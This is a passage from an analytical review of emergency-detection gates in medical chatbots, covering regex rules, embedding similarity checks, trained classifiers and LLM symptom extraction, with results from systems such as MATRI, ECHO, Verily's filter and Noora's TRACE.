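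Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap but not closed it, though the evidence comes from other tasks. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment analysis, using English mixed with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in plain English and 61.2% in the most heavily mixed text. Because the baseline here is English rather than native script, these results can't be compared directly with those of Khullar and colleagues.

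*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write romanised text. GPT-5.5 produced no unusable answers among 142 in Hindi and 142 in Telugu, and two in Kannada. Claude Opus 4.8 produced none in Hindi, four in Telugu and five in Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Noora uses to translate its messages, produced 10 in Hindi, 25 in Telugu and 19 in Kannada. Gemini may read romanised text better than it writes it.

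By contrast, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models detected hate speech more consistently in romanised Urdu than in Urdu script, although it had only one romanised dataset for that task. Repeating the test by Khullar and colleagues on the same messages with current models would settle the matter for emergencies.

### Symptoms that nobody has now

Some false alarms occur because a pattern matches part of a word. One printed pattern for domestic violence, `he\s+(hit|hurts?)\s+me`, has no word boundary (`\b`) before "he", so it matches the end of "headache" in "My headache hurts me". Adding `\b` would fix this, but the pattern would then miss "she hit me", which a woman might write about her mother-in-law.

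Other messages mention a real danger sign that the writer doesn't have at the moment:

- "When should I worry about chest pain?"
- "I had a seizure in my last pregnancy. Is it safe to try again?"
- "My sister had heavy bleeding after delivery. How can I avoid it?"

The printed rules treat all of these as emergencies, so each woman gets the emergency template and no answer to her question. The first question is one a maternal-health service should want women to ask.

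Adding "when", "last pregnancy" and "my sister" to the guard would stop these alarms, but it would also cancel real ones. A woman who asks "What should I do when there is heavy bleeding?" may be bleeding as she types. Khullar and colleagues therefore instructed their models to "treat questions as reports of situations that occurred". Noora's team took the opposite view. Its language model read a question about an unborn baby's lungs as breathlessness in the mother, and the team classed this as an error to correct.

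I expect the right choice depends on who receives the alarm. A nurse spends a moment reading a false alarm, but a patient whose answer is replaced by one gets a frightening message and no help with her question. A sensible compromise for an automated gate is to answer these questions and put the warning above the answer, as MATRI already does with same-day messages.

Misfires seem to have been rare in MATRI's test on real questions, since the experts agreed with all four emergency templates.

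### Finding and repairing the failures

The main argument for written rules is that someone can trace each of these failures to a line of text and fix it. But a fix can also make a rule catch ordinary messages. Loosening `heavy\s+bleed` to `heavy.*bleed` would catch "heavy vaginal bleeding", but also "I lifted a heavy bag, can that cause bleeding?" So the old messages that a developer reruns after each change should include ordinary ones that the gate should let through.

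The harder part is finding the failures. Someone may complain about a false alarm, but a missed emergency looks like any other message that passed unless a person or another program checks it. At Noora, nurses see the messages and can mark emergencies that the system missed. When a chatbot answers patients directly, no nurse sees the messages, so the operator has to search for missed emergencies.

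Reviewers can start with cancelled matches. If the program recorded each one, a reviewer could read them in a batch and would soon find the case of the woman with chest pain. Reviewers can also check the later model's escalations, where each real emergency that the gate missed is a candidate for a new rule. Neither method finds emergencies that both the gate and the model missed, so a weekly review also needs to include messages that raised no alarm.

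Clinicians can keep up this work if the rules are easy enough to edit. At Noora, they have added 48 rules since June 2026 without needing engineers to re-evaluate the language model. Noora's rules refer to named symptoms that a language model has already picked out of the message, so one new rule covers every phrasing the model recognises. But a rule written as a text pattern covers only the wording its author thought of, and a doctor who wants to change it has to learn the notation or ask a programmer.

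## Gates built from trained classifiers

A classifier gives each message a score and escalates it if the score passes a threshold. Its developers supply example messages instead of listing the wordings it should catch. The classifier compares new messages with those examples or learns a pattern from them, so it can recognise a sentence that nobody anticipated. But it lacks the main strength of a written rule, because no single line of the program explains why one message passed and another didn't. The classifiers in clinical chatbots range from a comparison with 22 stored phrases to a full language model with written instructions.

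### Comparing messages by meaning

Many of these classifiers start from an embedding. A small neural network, the encoder, turns a message into a list of numbers of fixed length, 768 of them in ECHO. During training, the encoder adjusts its numbers until related texts get similar lists. A program then measures how alike two lists are, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

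To get the top line, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. In principle, a score near 1 means two texts are about the same thing and a score near 0 means they are unrelated, but with some encoders few pairs of texts score low.

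### The similarity check in MATRI

MATRI runs its similarity check only when no written rule has matched. Jha and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a lightweight general-purpose encoder, to compare the message with the stored descriptions of emergencies that apply to the woman's life stage. The program keeps only the highest score. It classifies the message as an emergency if that score is 0.50 or more, and as same-day if it is at least 0.30 but below 0.50. Messages with lower scores pass. The scores in this table are invented to show the procedure.

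| Message | Highest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Blood keeps running down my legs" | 0.62 | Emergency now |
| "My head is pounding and everything looks fuzzy" | 0.41 | Same day |
| "Which fruits have iron?" | 0.18 | Pass |

Severe headache with changes in vision, as in the second message, is an emergency in pregnancy under MATRI's own policy, but the check treats it as a same-day problem. All the stored descriptions are of emergencies, so a middling score can mean either a milder problem or an emergency described in unusual words, and the check treats both as same-day. A separate set of same-day descriptions would let the program compare the message with both kinds of problem and pick the closer match.

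Jha and colleagues' pseudocode translates a message before triage, but their list of settings puts translation after triage. The pseudocode's order is the right one to copy because the encoder needs English text.

The paper doesn't give a separate accuracy figure for the similarity check or distinguish its matches from rule matches, so readers can't tell how many emergencies the encoder found.

### "No chest pain" looks like chest pain

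Encoders are good at recognising a topic but much worse at detecting negation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) measured the similarity of paired clinical phrases using the same encoder as MATRI. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, while a history of diabetes and no history of diabetes scored 0.82. The team preferred an encoder trained on medical text, but still recommended handling negation with rules.

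In MATRI, this weakness can undo the negation guard's correction. When a woman writes "I do not have chest pain", the guard cancels the rule's match. No other rule matches, so the gate runs the similarity check on the same sentence. If one of the stored descriptions is about chest pain, the score will probably be well above 0.50, and she will get the emergency template anyway. The same weakness can also help catch a real emergency. If she writes "I have never had such heavy bleeding", the guard wrongly cancels the match, but the similarity check may well escalate the message because its encoder pays little attention to "never".

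Larger and newer encoders have the same problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used a program to negate ordinary English sentences and compared each negation with its original. Every recent encoder tested gave these pairs similarity scores between 0.6 and 1. Raw scores can mislead, because one family of encoders scored unrelated sentences in that range too. A comparison with paraphrases is better evidence. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders still placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to the paraphrase in about 23% of cases. Cao reduced the problem without retraining by giving more weight to the positions in the embedding that respond to negation, but would apply the weights only to tasks where negation matters, since other tasks depend more on topic.

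A small biomedical test gives similar evidence. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), negated sentences and sentences with opposite meanings had higher average similarity scores than pairs that experts had judged highly similar. The test set was too small for a significance test.

Missing a symptom that a patient only implies is more dangerous than raising a false alarm over one the patient denies. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) tested encoders that match requests to a user's intention. The encoders put sentences that reject an intention closer to it than sentences that only imply it, as "I am hungry" implies wanting to order food. A gate with the same bias could score "I am not bleeding heavily" above "I've changed my clothes three times since lunch and I feel faint". Lowering the threshold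 enough to catch the second message would also escalate the first.

Severity is a similar problem, although the evidence is thinner. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which describes an encoder for radiology reports, points out that general-purpose training doesn't specify how much a mismatch in severity matters clinically. Its developers trained the encoder to rank pairs of reports by clinical agreement. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) first tried using cosine similarity to decide whether two findings matched, but found no threshold that could handle negations, contradictory phrases that looked alike, and synonyms that looked different. It switched to a language model, which did better once its instructions included an example saying that "severe x" and "mild x" are different.

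Neither project tested patients' messages, but the same difficulty applies to them. "Light bleeding" and "heavy bleeding" share a topic and differ by one word, but that word can determine whether a pregnant woman should go to hospital.

### ECHO's two layers

ECHO, the Turkish assistant, uses both written rules and a trained classifier. Before either runs, a memory lookup adds stored facts about the patient to the message. These facts could help, since tightness in the chest is more concerning in a patient with heart disease. But if the rules read the added text, a note about an old overdose might falsely trigger the crisis rule when the patient asks an ordinary question about tablets. Külçe and colleagues don't specify which parts of the text each layer reads.

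The crisis rule in the first layer requires a drug word near a self-harm word. In English, "I want to take all my pills and die" would match but "I want to die" would not. Requiring both words avoids alarms over ordinary questions about medicines, but it leaves every suicidal message that doesn't mention a drug to the second layer. The second layer must also handle every medical emergency, because the first has no patterns for symptoms such as chest pain or bleeding.

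The second layer is a graph-based classifier, which judges a message partly by the company it keeps. It works in five steps:

1. A multilingual encoder turns the message into 768 numbers, and a small network condenses them to 512.
2. The program consults a graph of 2,029 labelled training messages. Some links join similar messages of the same class. Others run from unsafe messages to safe ones that look like them, in classes that the developers had seen the classifier confuse.
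3. The classifier moves each message's numbers towards those of its same-class neighbours. In each round, H(next) = 0.8 × A × H(now) + 0.2 × H(start), where H holds the numbers for all the messages and A records the links. The last term keeps a message from drifting too far from its own meaning. The classifier runs two rounds.
4. A correction pushes the numbers away from the lookalikes in other classes.
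5. One output labels the message safe or unsafe, and another assigns it to one of nine classes, including acute medical risk, self-harm risk and mild emotional stress.

The developers gave missed unsafe messages a weight of 15 in training, which pushes the classifier towards raising alarms. They tested it on 508 held-out Turkish queries and compared it with four language models that had instructions but no training on the task.

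| Classifier | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages let through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO's full classifier | 90.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Simple network without the graph | 85.8% | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.5% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 44.5% | 69.5% |

Two of the language models caught slightly more unsafe messages than ECHO's classifier, although Llama 3.1 8B did so by flagging more than half of the safe ones. The comparison shows that a small trained classifier can match general models of that generation at much lower cost.

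The graph contributed less than its complexity suggests. If the test set had 254 unsafe and 254 safe messages, which fits the percentages, the full classifier caught 12 more unsafe messages than the simple network and raised five more false alarms. A version that only pulled messages towards their same-class neighbours caught as many unsafe messages as the full classifier and raised one more false alarm, so the correction for lookalikes added almost nothing to this result.

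The 90.6% also doesn't measure ECHO's sensitivity to emergencies, because "unsafe" includes attempts to manipulate the chatbot and questions about harmful treatments. Külçe and colleagues don't report how many acute medical risks or self-harm messages the classifier caught.

They describe its typical miss, a serious symptom phrased as a routine question. An invented example is "Which tea is good for the crushing feeling in my chest since this morning?" Most questions about tea are harmless, so the encoder may place this one among harmless neighbours, and the graph then pulls it further towards them. Neighbours also don't help with a rare symptom if the training set contains nothing like it.

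A written rule that looks for "crushing" near "chest" would catch the question about tea, however casually the patient asked it. Adding such rules to ECHO's first layer would barely slow it down. They would cause false alarms of their own but cover a known weakness of the classifier.

### A language model as the classifier

Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet, built a crisis filter by giving a language model detailed instructions. The filter first decides whether a message shows a mental-health crisis, then identifies the type. It is placed where a gate would be, but it has to call the model for every message.

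Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested the filter on two sets of messages. Language models wrote the 1,800 messages in the first set, half of which involve crises such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and neglect. The second set contains 794 mental-health messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, which clinicians relabelled for the study. They also ran two general-purpose moderation models on the same messages.

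| Filter | Sensitivity, first set | Specificity, first set | Sensitivity, second set | Specificity, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

Verily's filter missed only nine of 900 crises in the first set, but that set was easy. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, such as "I want to kill myself", while the non-crisis half of the set was about topics like appointments, insurance and diet. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly, whereas Noora's clinicians agreed on only 83% of real messages from patients. If all nine misses were among the 80 or so ambiguous crisis messages, the filter's sensitivity to ambiguous messages would be about 89%.

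OpenAI's 0.419 also needs careful interpretation, because its moderation model wasn't designed to cover all of Verily's categories. The model's sensitivity ranged from 0.097 to 0.916 depending on the type of crisis. On the second set, which focuses on suicide and self-harm, it caught 88%. The 0.419 is a good reason not to use a general moderation filter as a complete crisis gate, but it doesn't show that the filter misses most suicidal messages.

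Eight of the nine authors worked for Verily and held equity in it, and the company also created the first dataset. The second dataset is a fairer test. Verily's filter still had the highest sensitivity on it, but its lead was much smaller, and the three filters' specificities did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Both datasets contained only standalone messages, so the study didn't test how the filter handles a crisis that emerges over several turns.

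*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial in which Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, used a trained classifier with 160 adults. The classifier checked everything that participants typed freely. The program never sent a flagged message to a language model, and instead offered the user a list of helplines.

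The trial reported that its safeguards were 100% successful, but this figure comes from a review of 2,207 generated replies for faults such as medical advice or a diagnosis, and does not measure how many crises the classifier missed. The developers, who all worked for Woebot Health, had told the people labelling its training messages to look for "clear intent" to harm oneself or others, or recent action. A classifier trained on those labels is unlikely to flag messages that only hint at such intent. The trial also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so there were few chances to observe the classifier missing a serious crisis.

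### Choosing among stored answers

LENOHA, the Japanese system for patients awaiting a procedure, uses its encoder to choose a full answer instead of a warning. Specialists supervised the collection of about 4,000 stored questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy, with several colloquial phrasings for each topic. If no stored question is close enough to the patient's message, the program treats the message as small talk and passes it to a local language model. The developers limit this model to brief, friendly, non-clinical replies.

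This design could handle emergencies if clinicians added them to the collection. A patient who asked about heavy bleeding after an extraction would then get specific instructions instead of a general template. Thousands of paraphrases should also cover patients' wording better than MATRI's 22 descriptions do.

The main risk is that the program returns a correct answer to a question the patient didn't ask. A patient who writes that her lip has been numb for two days might get the stored reply that tells patients before surgery about the risk of numbness. Sato and colleagues measured only whether the encoder separated clinical questions from small talk, not whether each clinical question got the right answer. Their best encoder's accuracy of 98.3% is therefore not the share of patients who would get a correct reply.

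### New patients and new wording

LENOHA's tests also show how easily a classifier's errors can change. Sato and colleagues chose each encoder's threshold on one set of messages, then tested it unchanged on another. Experts reviewed both sets, which differed mainly in the language models that had drafted them. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and specificity.

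| Encoder and procedure | Clinical questions missed, first set | Clinical questions missed, second set | Small talk taken as clinical, first set | Small talk taken as clinical, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, tooth extraction | 0% | 10% | 42.5% | 7% |
| MiniLM, gastroscopy | 6.5% | 5% | 8.5% | 2% |
| SBERT, tooth extraction | 0.5% | 5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| SBERT, gastroscopy | 6.5% | 9% | 8% | 24% |
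| E5-large-instruct, tooth extraction | 0.5% | 1% | 5.5% | 3% |
| E5-large-instruct, gastroscopy | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

For tooth extraction, MiniLM's overall accuracy rose from 79% on the first set to 92% on the second, while the share of clinical questions it missed rose from zero to one in ten. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The largest encoder held up well, which suggests that a better encoder reduces the problem. But both sets used tidy sentences in standard Japanese, and real patients' messages would differ from them far more than the two sets differ from each other.

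Unfamiliar slang, spelling or dialect is one reason classifiers miss emergencies. An encoder represents a message by its resemblance to text in its training data, so unfamiliar wording can move an emergency away from the examples it should match. A fixed threshold makes this worse, because a small general drop in scores can push many emergencies below it at once.

A filter's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of non-crisis messages it receives. Verily's filter raised false alarms on 0.8% of non-crisis messages in the first set and 14.1% in the second, while its sensitivity barely changed. This is probably because messages about sadness or a past suicide attempt are much harder to distinguish from a crisis than questions about a bill. A false alarm rate measured on billing questions therefore can't predict the rate in a counselling service, even before allowing for how rare real crises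 are there.

ECHO was tested on 508 held-out messages from the same annotated dataset as its training messages, so the test doesn't measure how well it works at a different hospital or with another group of patients. Its results there could be considerably worse.

A developer who moves a classifier to a new service should therefore label a sample of that service's messages and choose the threshold again. The same applies when the encoder changes. On tooth extraction, the best threshold was 0.722 for MiniLM and 0.904 for E5-large-instruct, so copying MATRI's 0.50 into a system with another encoder would be a mistake. Sato and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, which weights the two equally. Clinicians may reasonably want an emergency gate to give more weight to sensitivity.

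### Repairing a classifier

When a classifier misses an emergency, a developer can lower the threshold, add training examples or retrain it. Each change also affects how the classifier handles other messages.

Lowering MATRI's emergency threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would catch an emergency that scored 0.47, but it would also escalate every other message scoring between 0.45 and 0.50, whatever its subject. Adding a stored description is more precise, though it can cause false alarms among messages that resemble the new description. It can't make the similarity check miss an emergency it previously caught, because MATRI keeps only the highest score, which a new description can raise but never lower.

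Retraining a classifier like ECHO's to recognise a missed stroke can also change its answer to a question about insulin, because it uses the same internal numbers for every decision. The developer has to repeat the whole test, and even if the total score improves, the new version may miss individual emergencies that the old one caught. A filter built from a prompted language model, like Verily's, is easier to edit because its instructions are in plain language. But adding a sentence to the instructions can also change decisions on unrelated messages, and if the operator rents the model, the supplier may replace it with a newer version.

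Külçe and colleagues plan to add paraphrases to ECHO's crisis rule and more examples of rare symptoms to the classifier's training data. The paraphrases are fairly easy to write, but the examples will take longer to collect because few patients report rare symptoms and the current classifier tends not to flag messages that mention them.

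## Language models that extract symptoms for fixed rules to judge

Some developers try to combine a language model's ability to interpret wording with rules that clinicians can edit. The model extracts the symptoms from each message, and fixed rules then determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency. Running the model delays every message by a few seconds.

Jagga and colleagues built TRACE, Noora Health's triage system, so that a language model extracts symptoms and fixed rules judge them. TRACE advises nurses and never answers patients. It flags messages that look urgent, and the nurses can overrule a flag, ask the patient for missing details and write the reply themselves. Like a screen placed before retrieval, it checks messages for emergencies, but a nurse still sees any emergency it misses.

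### One message through TRACE

Suppose a woman in her eighth month of pregnancy writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which is romanised Hindi for "the baby isn't moving".

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the message into English.
2. The same model extracts the symptoms. It works from a vocabulary in which Noora's clinicians mapped 745 phrasings to 184 standard symptoms, and here it returns "reduced fetal movement". It also notes any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy, and writes a short rationale.
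3. A program applies the clinicians' 231 rules to the symptom, the context, the patient's stored profile and the type of care she enrolled for. Of these rules, 141 need only a symptom. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. Her profile puts her in the third trimester, and reduced fetal movement in the second or third trimester counts as an emergency.
4. The nurse sees the flag and decides what to do.

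Other combination rules treat leg pain in pregnancy as an emergency only when it occurs with swelling and redness, and leg swelling after birth as an emergency only when it occurs with chest pain or trouble breathing.

Translation is the least controlled step. Khullar and colleagues found that translating native-script messages into English lowered triage scores by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen3-80B. For romanised messages, converting to native script scored about a point higher than translating into English. Noora translates every message, so it may lose a little accuracy on those the model could have read untranslated.

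### Who applies the rules matters less than having them

Noora's team compared four systems on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same translations. In the first, which TRACE replaced, the model judged urgency from a flat list of danger signs. In the second, the model judged urgency from the clinicians' structured rules. The other two were TRACE with and without the step that infers context from the message. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the times and costs exclude translation.

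| System | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | Median time | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 | 4.49 s | $0.99 |
| Model with structured rules | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 2.72 s | $0.60 |
| TRACE without inferred context | 119 | 71 | 0.810 | 0.626 | 1.96 s | $0.82 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 2.55 s | $0.93 |

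The big gain came from writing down the clinicians' rules, which the model could then apply well enough. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 0.483 to 0.646 with the list and 0.776 to 0.891 with the rules, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Moving the decision out of the model made no measurable difference to accuracy. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the model with the rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms, and the intervals for both sensitivity and precision overlap. The overlap doesn't prove the two are equally good, because 147 emergencies are too few to separate them this way. Since both systems judged the same messages, counting the cases where only one of them was right would have been more likely to detect a difference.

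The results for smaller groups are even less certain. Among 32 emergencies in high-risk pregnancies, TRACE caught about 29 and the model with the rules about 26. Among 54 in routine antenatal care, TRACE caught about 41 and the model with the rules about 46. About half of TRACE's flags in postnatal care were wrong.

So the case for TRACE is that its mistakes can be traced and repaired. At 50,000 messages a month, it costs only about $16.50 more than the model with the rules, although Jagga and colleagues call the extra cost an obstacle as the service grows. For a chatbot that answers patients directly, the delay matters more than the money, but it is also modest. The 28 emergencies that TRACE missed are a greater concern for an operator who wants to copy the design, because no nurse would be reading those messages in a chatbot.

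Sensitivity may also be lower at other services, because Noora's clinicians both wrote the rules and labelled the test messages. Another service would have to write its own rules before it could expect similar results.

### Why nurses reject fewer flags than the test predicts

Since Noora put TRACE into service in June 2026, it has flagged 28,535 messages, or 18.7% of the total, and nurses have marked 17.8% of those flags as wrong. In the test, 38% of flags were wrong.

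A lower share of emergencies among live messages can't explain the gap, because it would make a larger share of TRACE's flags wrong. Emergencies made up 34% of the test set. If they made up only 20% of live messages and TRACE's error rates stayed the same, about 56% of its flags would be wrong.

The ordinary messages in the live service must be easier than those in the test. TRACE wrongly flagged 73 of the 280 non-emergencies in the test, or 26%. At that rate it would flag about a quarter of all messages even in a service with no emergencies, but it flagged only 18.7% in the live service. This comparison doesn't depend on anything the nurses did. The clinicians' changes to the rules since the test may also have lowered the rate, though new rules usually add flags.

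The nurses' behaviour could account for the rest. A flag counts as correct unless a nurse marks it as wrong, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses working under time pressure make mistakes and don't always follow the protocol. A busy nurse may deal with a doubtful flag without marking it as wrong. The clinicians would have to relabel a random sample of live flags to find out how much this matters. Noora is setting up a check of the nurses' corrections.

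The 17.8% also doesn't show that TRACE reduced false alarms. Noora replaced the old system partly because it raised too many false alarms, but the paper doesn't give the old system's false-alarm rate in live use, and in the test it raised fewer than TRACE did. The nurses didn't report more missed emergencies than before, but this is only weak evidence that misses didn't increase, because it covers only those the nurses noticed and recorded.

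### Where the chain breaks

Jagga and colleagues trace four of TRACE's mistakes to their causes. In one, the model read the question about an unborn baby's lungs as breathlessness in the mother. The table shows the other three.

| Message | TRACE's mistake | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pregnant woman's blood pressure has increased, BP is 167" | Missed emergency | The rule for severe high blood pressure covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she had enrolled for general health | Apply the rule to every pregnancy |
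| "The operation date has passed and 9 months have been completed" | Missed emergency | The vocabulary had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy | Add the symptom and a rule |
| "It's been 1 month since my C-section, bleeding still not stopped" | False alarm | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding after birth | Narrow the rule |

In the blood-pressure case, the model correctly translated the message, recognised severe hypertension and worked out that the patient was pregnant, but the rule still missed her because of a field on an enrolment form. A model judging the whole message might well have caught her.

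Clinicians can make the first and third repairs without affecting what the language model extracts. The repair for the overdue pregnancy adds an entry to the vocabulary, which is part of the model's input each time it extracts symptoms. The new entry could change what the model extracts from other messages, so the team should test it again. A narrower rule for bleeding after birth may miss a late haemorrhage, so clinicians should still rerun old messages after a rule change. This takes little computing because it can reuse the symptoms already extracted.

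The four cases are examples. Jagga and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 missed emergencies came from translation, extraction, context or rules, so it isn't clear which step most needs work.

### Is a baby that moves less an emergency?

The woman whose baby has stopped moving gets a different verdict from MATRI. Jha and colleagues put both "not moving" and "fewer kicks" in the same-day group, though their later model may still rate her message as more urgent. TRACE's vocabulary also merges the two complaints, mapping "baby is not moving" to "reduced fetal movement", but TRACE treats both as emergencies.

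British and Irish guidance is closer to Noora's rule. *Altered Fetal Movements* (Adamson, Shaw and Little, 2026), the guideline for maternity units in Wales, states that women should not wait until the next day to seek advice and forbids staff to offer an appointment for later the same day. From 22 weeks, a woman should have a full initial assessment within 15 minutes of arriving at the unit. In Ireland, the HSE's *Reduced Fetal Movements* (2024) instructs maternity staff to ask every woman who reports the symptom at 28 weeks or later to come in immediately.

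Indian guidance is less strict. The *Standard Treatment Workflow (STW) for Ante-natal Management of Normal Pregnancy*, from India's national medical research council (ICMR), lists decreased or absent fetal movement after 28 weeks among the danger signals that a woman should report to a health facility. It sets no time limit, so both systems are compatible with it.

The disagreement is partly about how to handle altered fetal movement, a common symptom that is usually harmless but occasionally the only warning of a death. According to the guideline by Adamson and colleagues, women report altered movement in up to 18% of pregnancies, and 70% of those women have a normal outcome. But up to 55% of women who have a stillbirth noticed reduced movement beforehand. The evidence that a rapid response saves babies is also weaker than the firm instructions suggest. In the AFFIRM trial, which the guideline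 cites, a standard package of scans and planned early birth led to more interventions without reducing deaths.

In late pregnancy, the immediate label seems the better choice for a chatbot that can't examine anyone. If the label is wrong, the woman makes an unnecessary trip to hospital, which can be a large burden for a rural family. A woman told "same day" may finish her work first, which the Welsh guideline is meant to prevent.

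Noora's rule probably starts too early. The second trimester begins at about 14 weeks, but Adamson and colleagues write that women first feel movement between 16 and 24 weeks, usually later in a first pregnancy. The Welsh guideline treats reduced movement as significant only after the routine anomaly scan, and before 22 weeks a midwife can listen for the heartbeat in a community clinic. Noora often has the due date on record, so its clinicians could write the rule in weeks instead of trimesters.

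These choices also affect the scores, so the two systems' sensitivities can't be compared directly. If both systems marked a motionless baby as same-day, Jha and colleagues would count the answer as correct, but Noora would count it as a missed emergency.

### Answering a guideline's questions

In TRACE, the model answers an open question about which symptoms a message contains. A model can also answer a fixed list of closed questions. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with 314 commercial guidelines that nurses use to triage adults by telephone.

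The input is the note a nurse writes during a call. The program finds the 50 guidelines whose titles best match the note, and the model picks one. Each guideline contains yes-or-no questions grouped by outcome, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. One question is whether the patient is vomiting blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model answers every question, and the program selects the most urgent outcome that has a "yes" answer.

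The team tested it with GPT-5.2 on 566 invented cases with 14 possible outcomes. A language model drafted the cases, and nurse editors from the guidelines' publisher revised them. Each case was built to test one question in one guideline.

| Method | Correct outcome | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the questions and a rule picks the outcome | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and picks the outcome | 90% | 5% | 4% |
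| Model searches the web | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

As in Noora's test, giving the model the clinicians' policy produced most of the improvement, and the fixed rule added a little more. On 50 of the cases, the system got 98% right, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five triage nurses.

The 47% figure overstates how dangerous the unaided model was. The model had to guess fine distinctions, such as whether the publisher wanted a patient to see a doctor within 24 hours or only to call one. When the team grouped the same answers into five levels of urgency, the unaided model placed 4% of cases too low and 35% too high, compared with 3% and 2% for the full system. On these cases, the guidelines mostly prevented false alarms. They did little to reduce missed emergencies because the unaided model missed few.

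Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that testing their system on cases written for its own guidelines is circular. They also tested it on two outside sets of short case descriptions, where its accuracy fell to 41% (43 cases) and 58% (37 cases). It placed 34% and 29% of those cases too low, partly because the team counts a failure to reach any outcome as too low. Clinical experts judged that the descriptions lacked the detail the guidelines need. The system treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent, which is unsafe when a patient sends only a few words on WhatsApp, though reasonable when a nurse has already asked the questions. The outside results are probably a better guide to how the system would perform on patients' own messages, but the team doesn't report the unaided model's score on those two sets.

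### Asking the patient

A chatbot can ask patients for details they leave out. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that questions patients using 100 yes-or-no flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide. It picks a chart based on the patient's age, sex and opening complaint. A language model then classifies each reply as yes, no, uncertain or off-topic, and the program moves to the next question only after a clear answer.

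On 2,000 opening complaints written by language models, the chatbot picked the right chart 84.7% of the time. The right chart was among the three closest matches in 95.3% of cases, so the team suggests showing patients all three as well as the chatbot's choice. The chatbot handled 99.1% of 37,200 invented replies acceptably. Asking again counted as acceptable, and a relevant reply counted as a failure only if the chatbot misread it and moved on confidently.

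The chatbot misread 1.9% of brief replies such as "Nope" in this way, and these errors add up over a conversation. If they were independent, about 9% of patients who gave five brief replies would be sent down a wrong branch of the chart at least once, and the system has no way to recover. Liu and colleagues tested the choice of chart and the handling of replies separately, in English and without real patients, so they did not measure how often whole conversations would end in the right advice.

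Asking questions also takes time, which a patient in an emergency may not have. The abdominal-pain chart begins by asking whether the patient has had similar pain that comes and goes, and a pregnant woman with severe pain and bleeding shouldn't have to answer that before the chatbot sends her to hospital. A quick check of the opening message can catch her case if she has already mentioned the bleeding, while the flowchart suits vague messages such as "I have a stomach ache".

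## What the patient receives when the gate fires

When MATRI's gate marks a message as an emergency, the sender gets one of three templates and no other reply. Besides the medical template, Jha and colleagues describe one for suicide and self-harm that gives a crisis line, with different numbers for India, the United States and Britain, and one for domestic violence that gives helplines.

The medical template contains only an instruction to seek emergency care. Because the same text has to cover seizures, haemorrhage and a feverish newborn, it can't explain what might be wrong. A woman with a severe headache and blurred vision reads that she should go to hospital. She doesn't read that the two symptoms together can mean dangerously high blood pressure, an explanation that might persuade her to go.

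### Choosing among the templates

A separate keyword search of the English version of the message picks the template. Every rule that can raise the alarm already belongs to a category such as haemorrhage or self-harm, but the published procedure doesn't pass that category on. Jha and colleagues don't print the keywords or specify what happens when the search finds no match.

This second search can fail even when the gate fires correctly. For example, "I can't go on anymore" contains no obvious word for suicide. If the program falls back on the medical template, it tells a suicidal woman to go to hospital but doesn't give her a crisis line.

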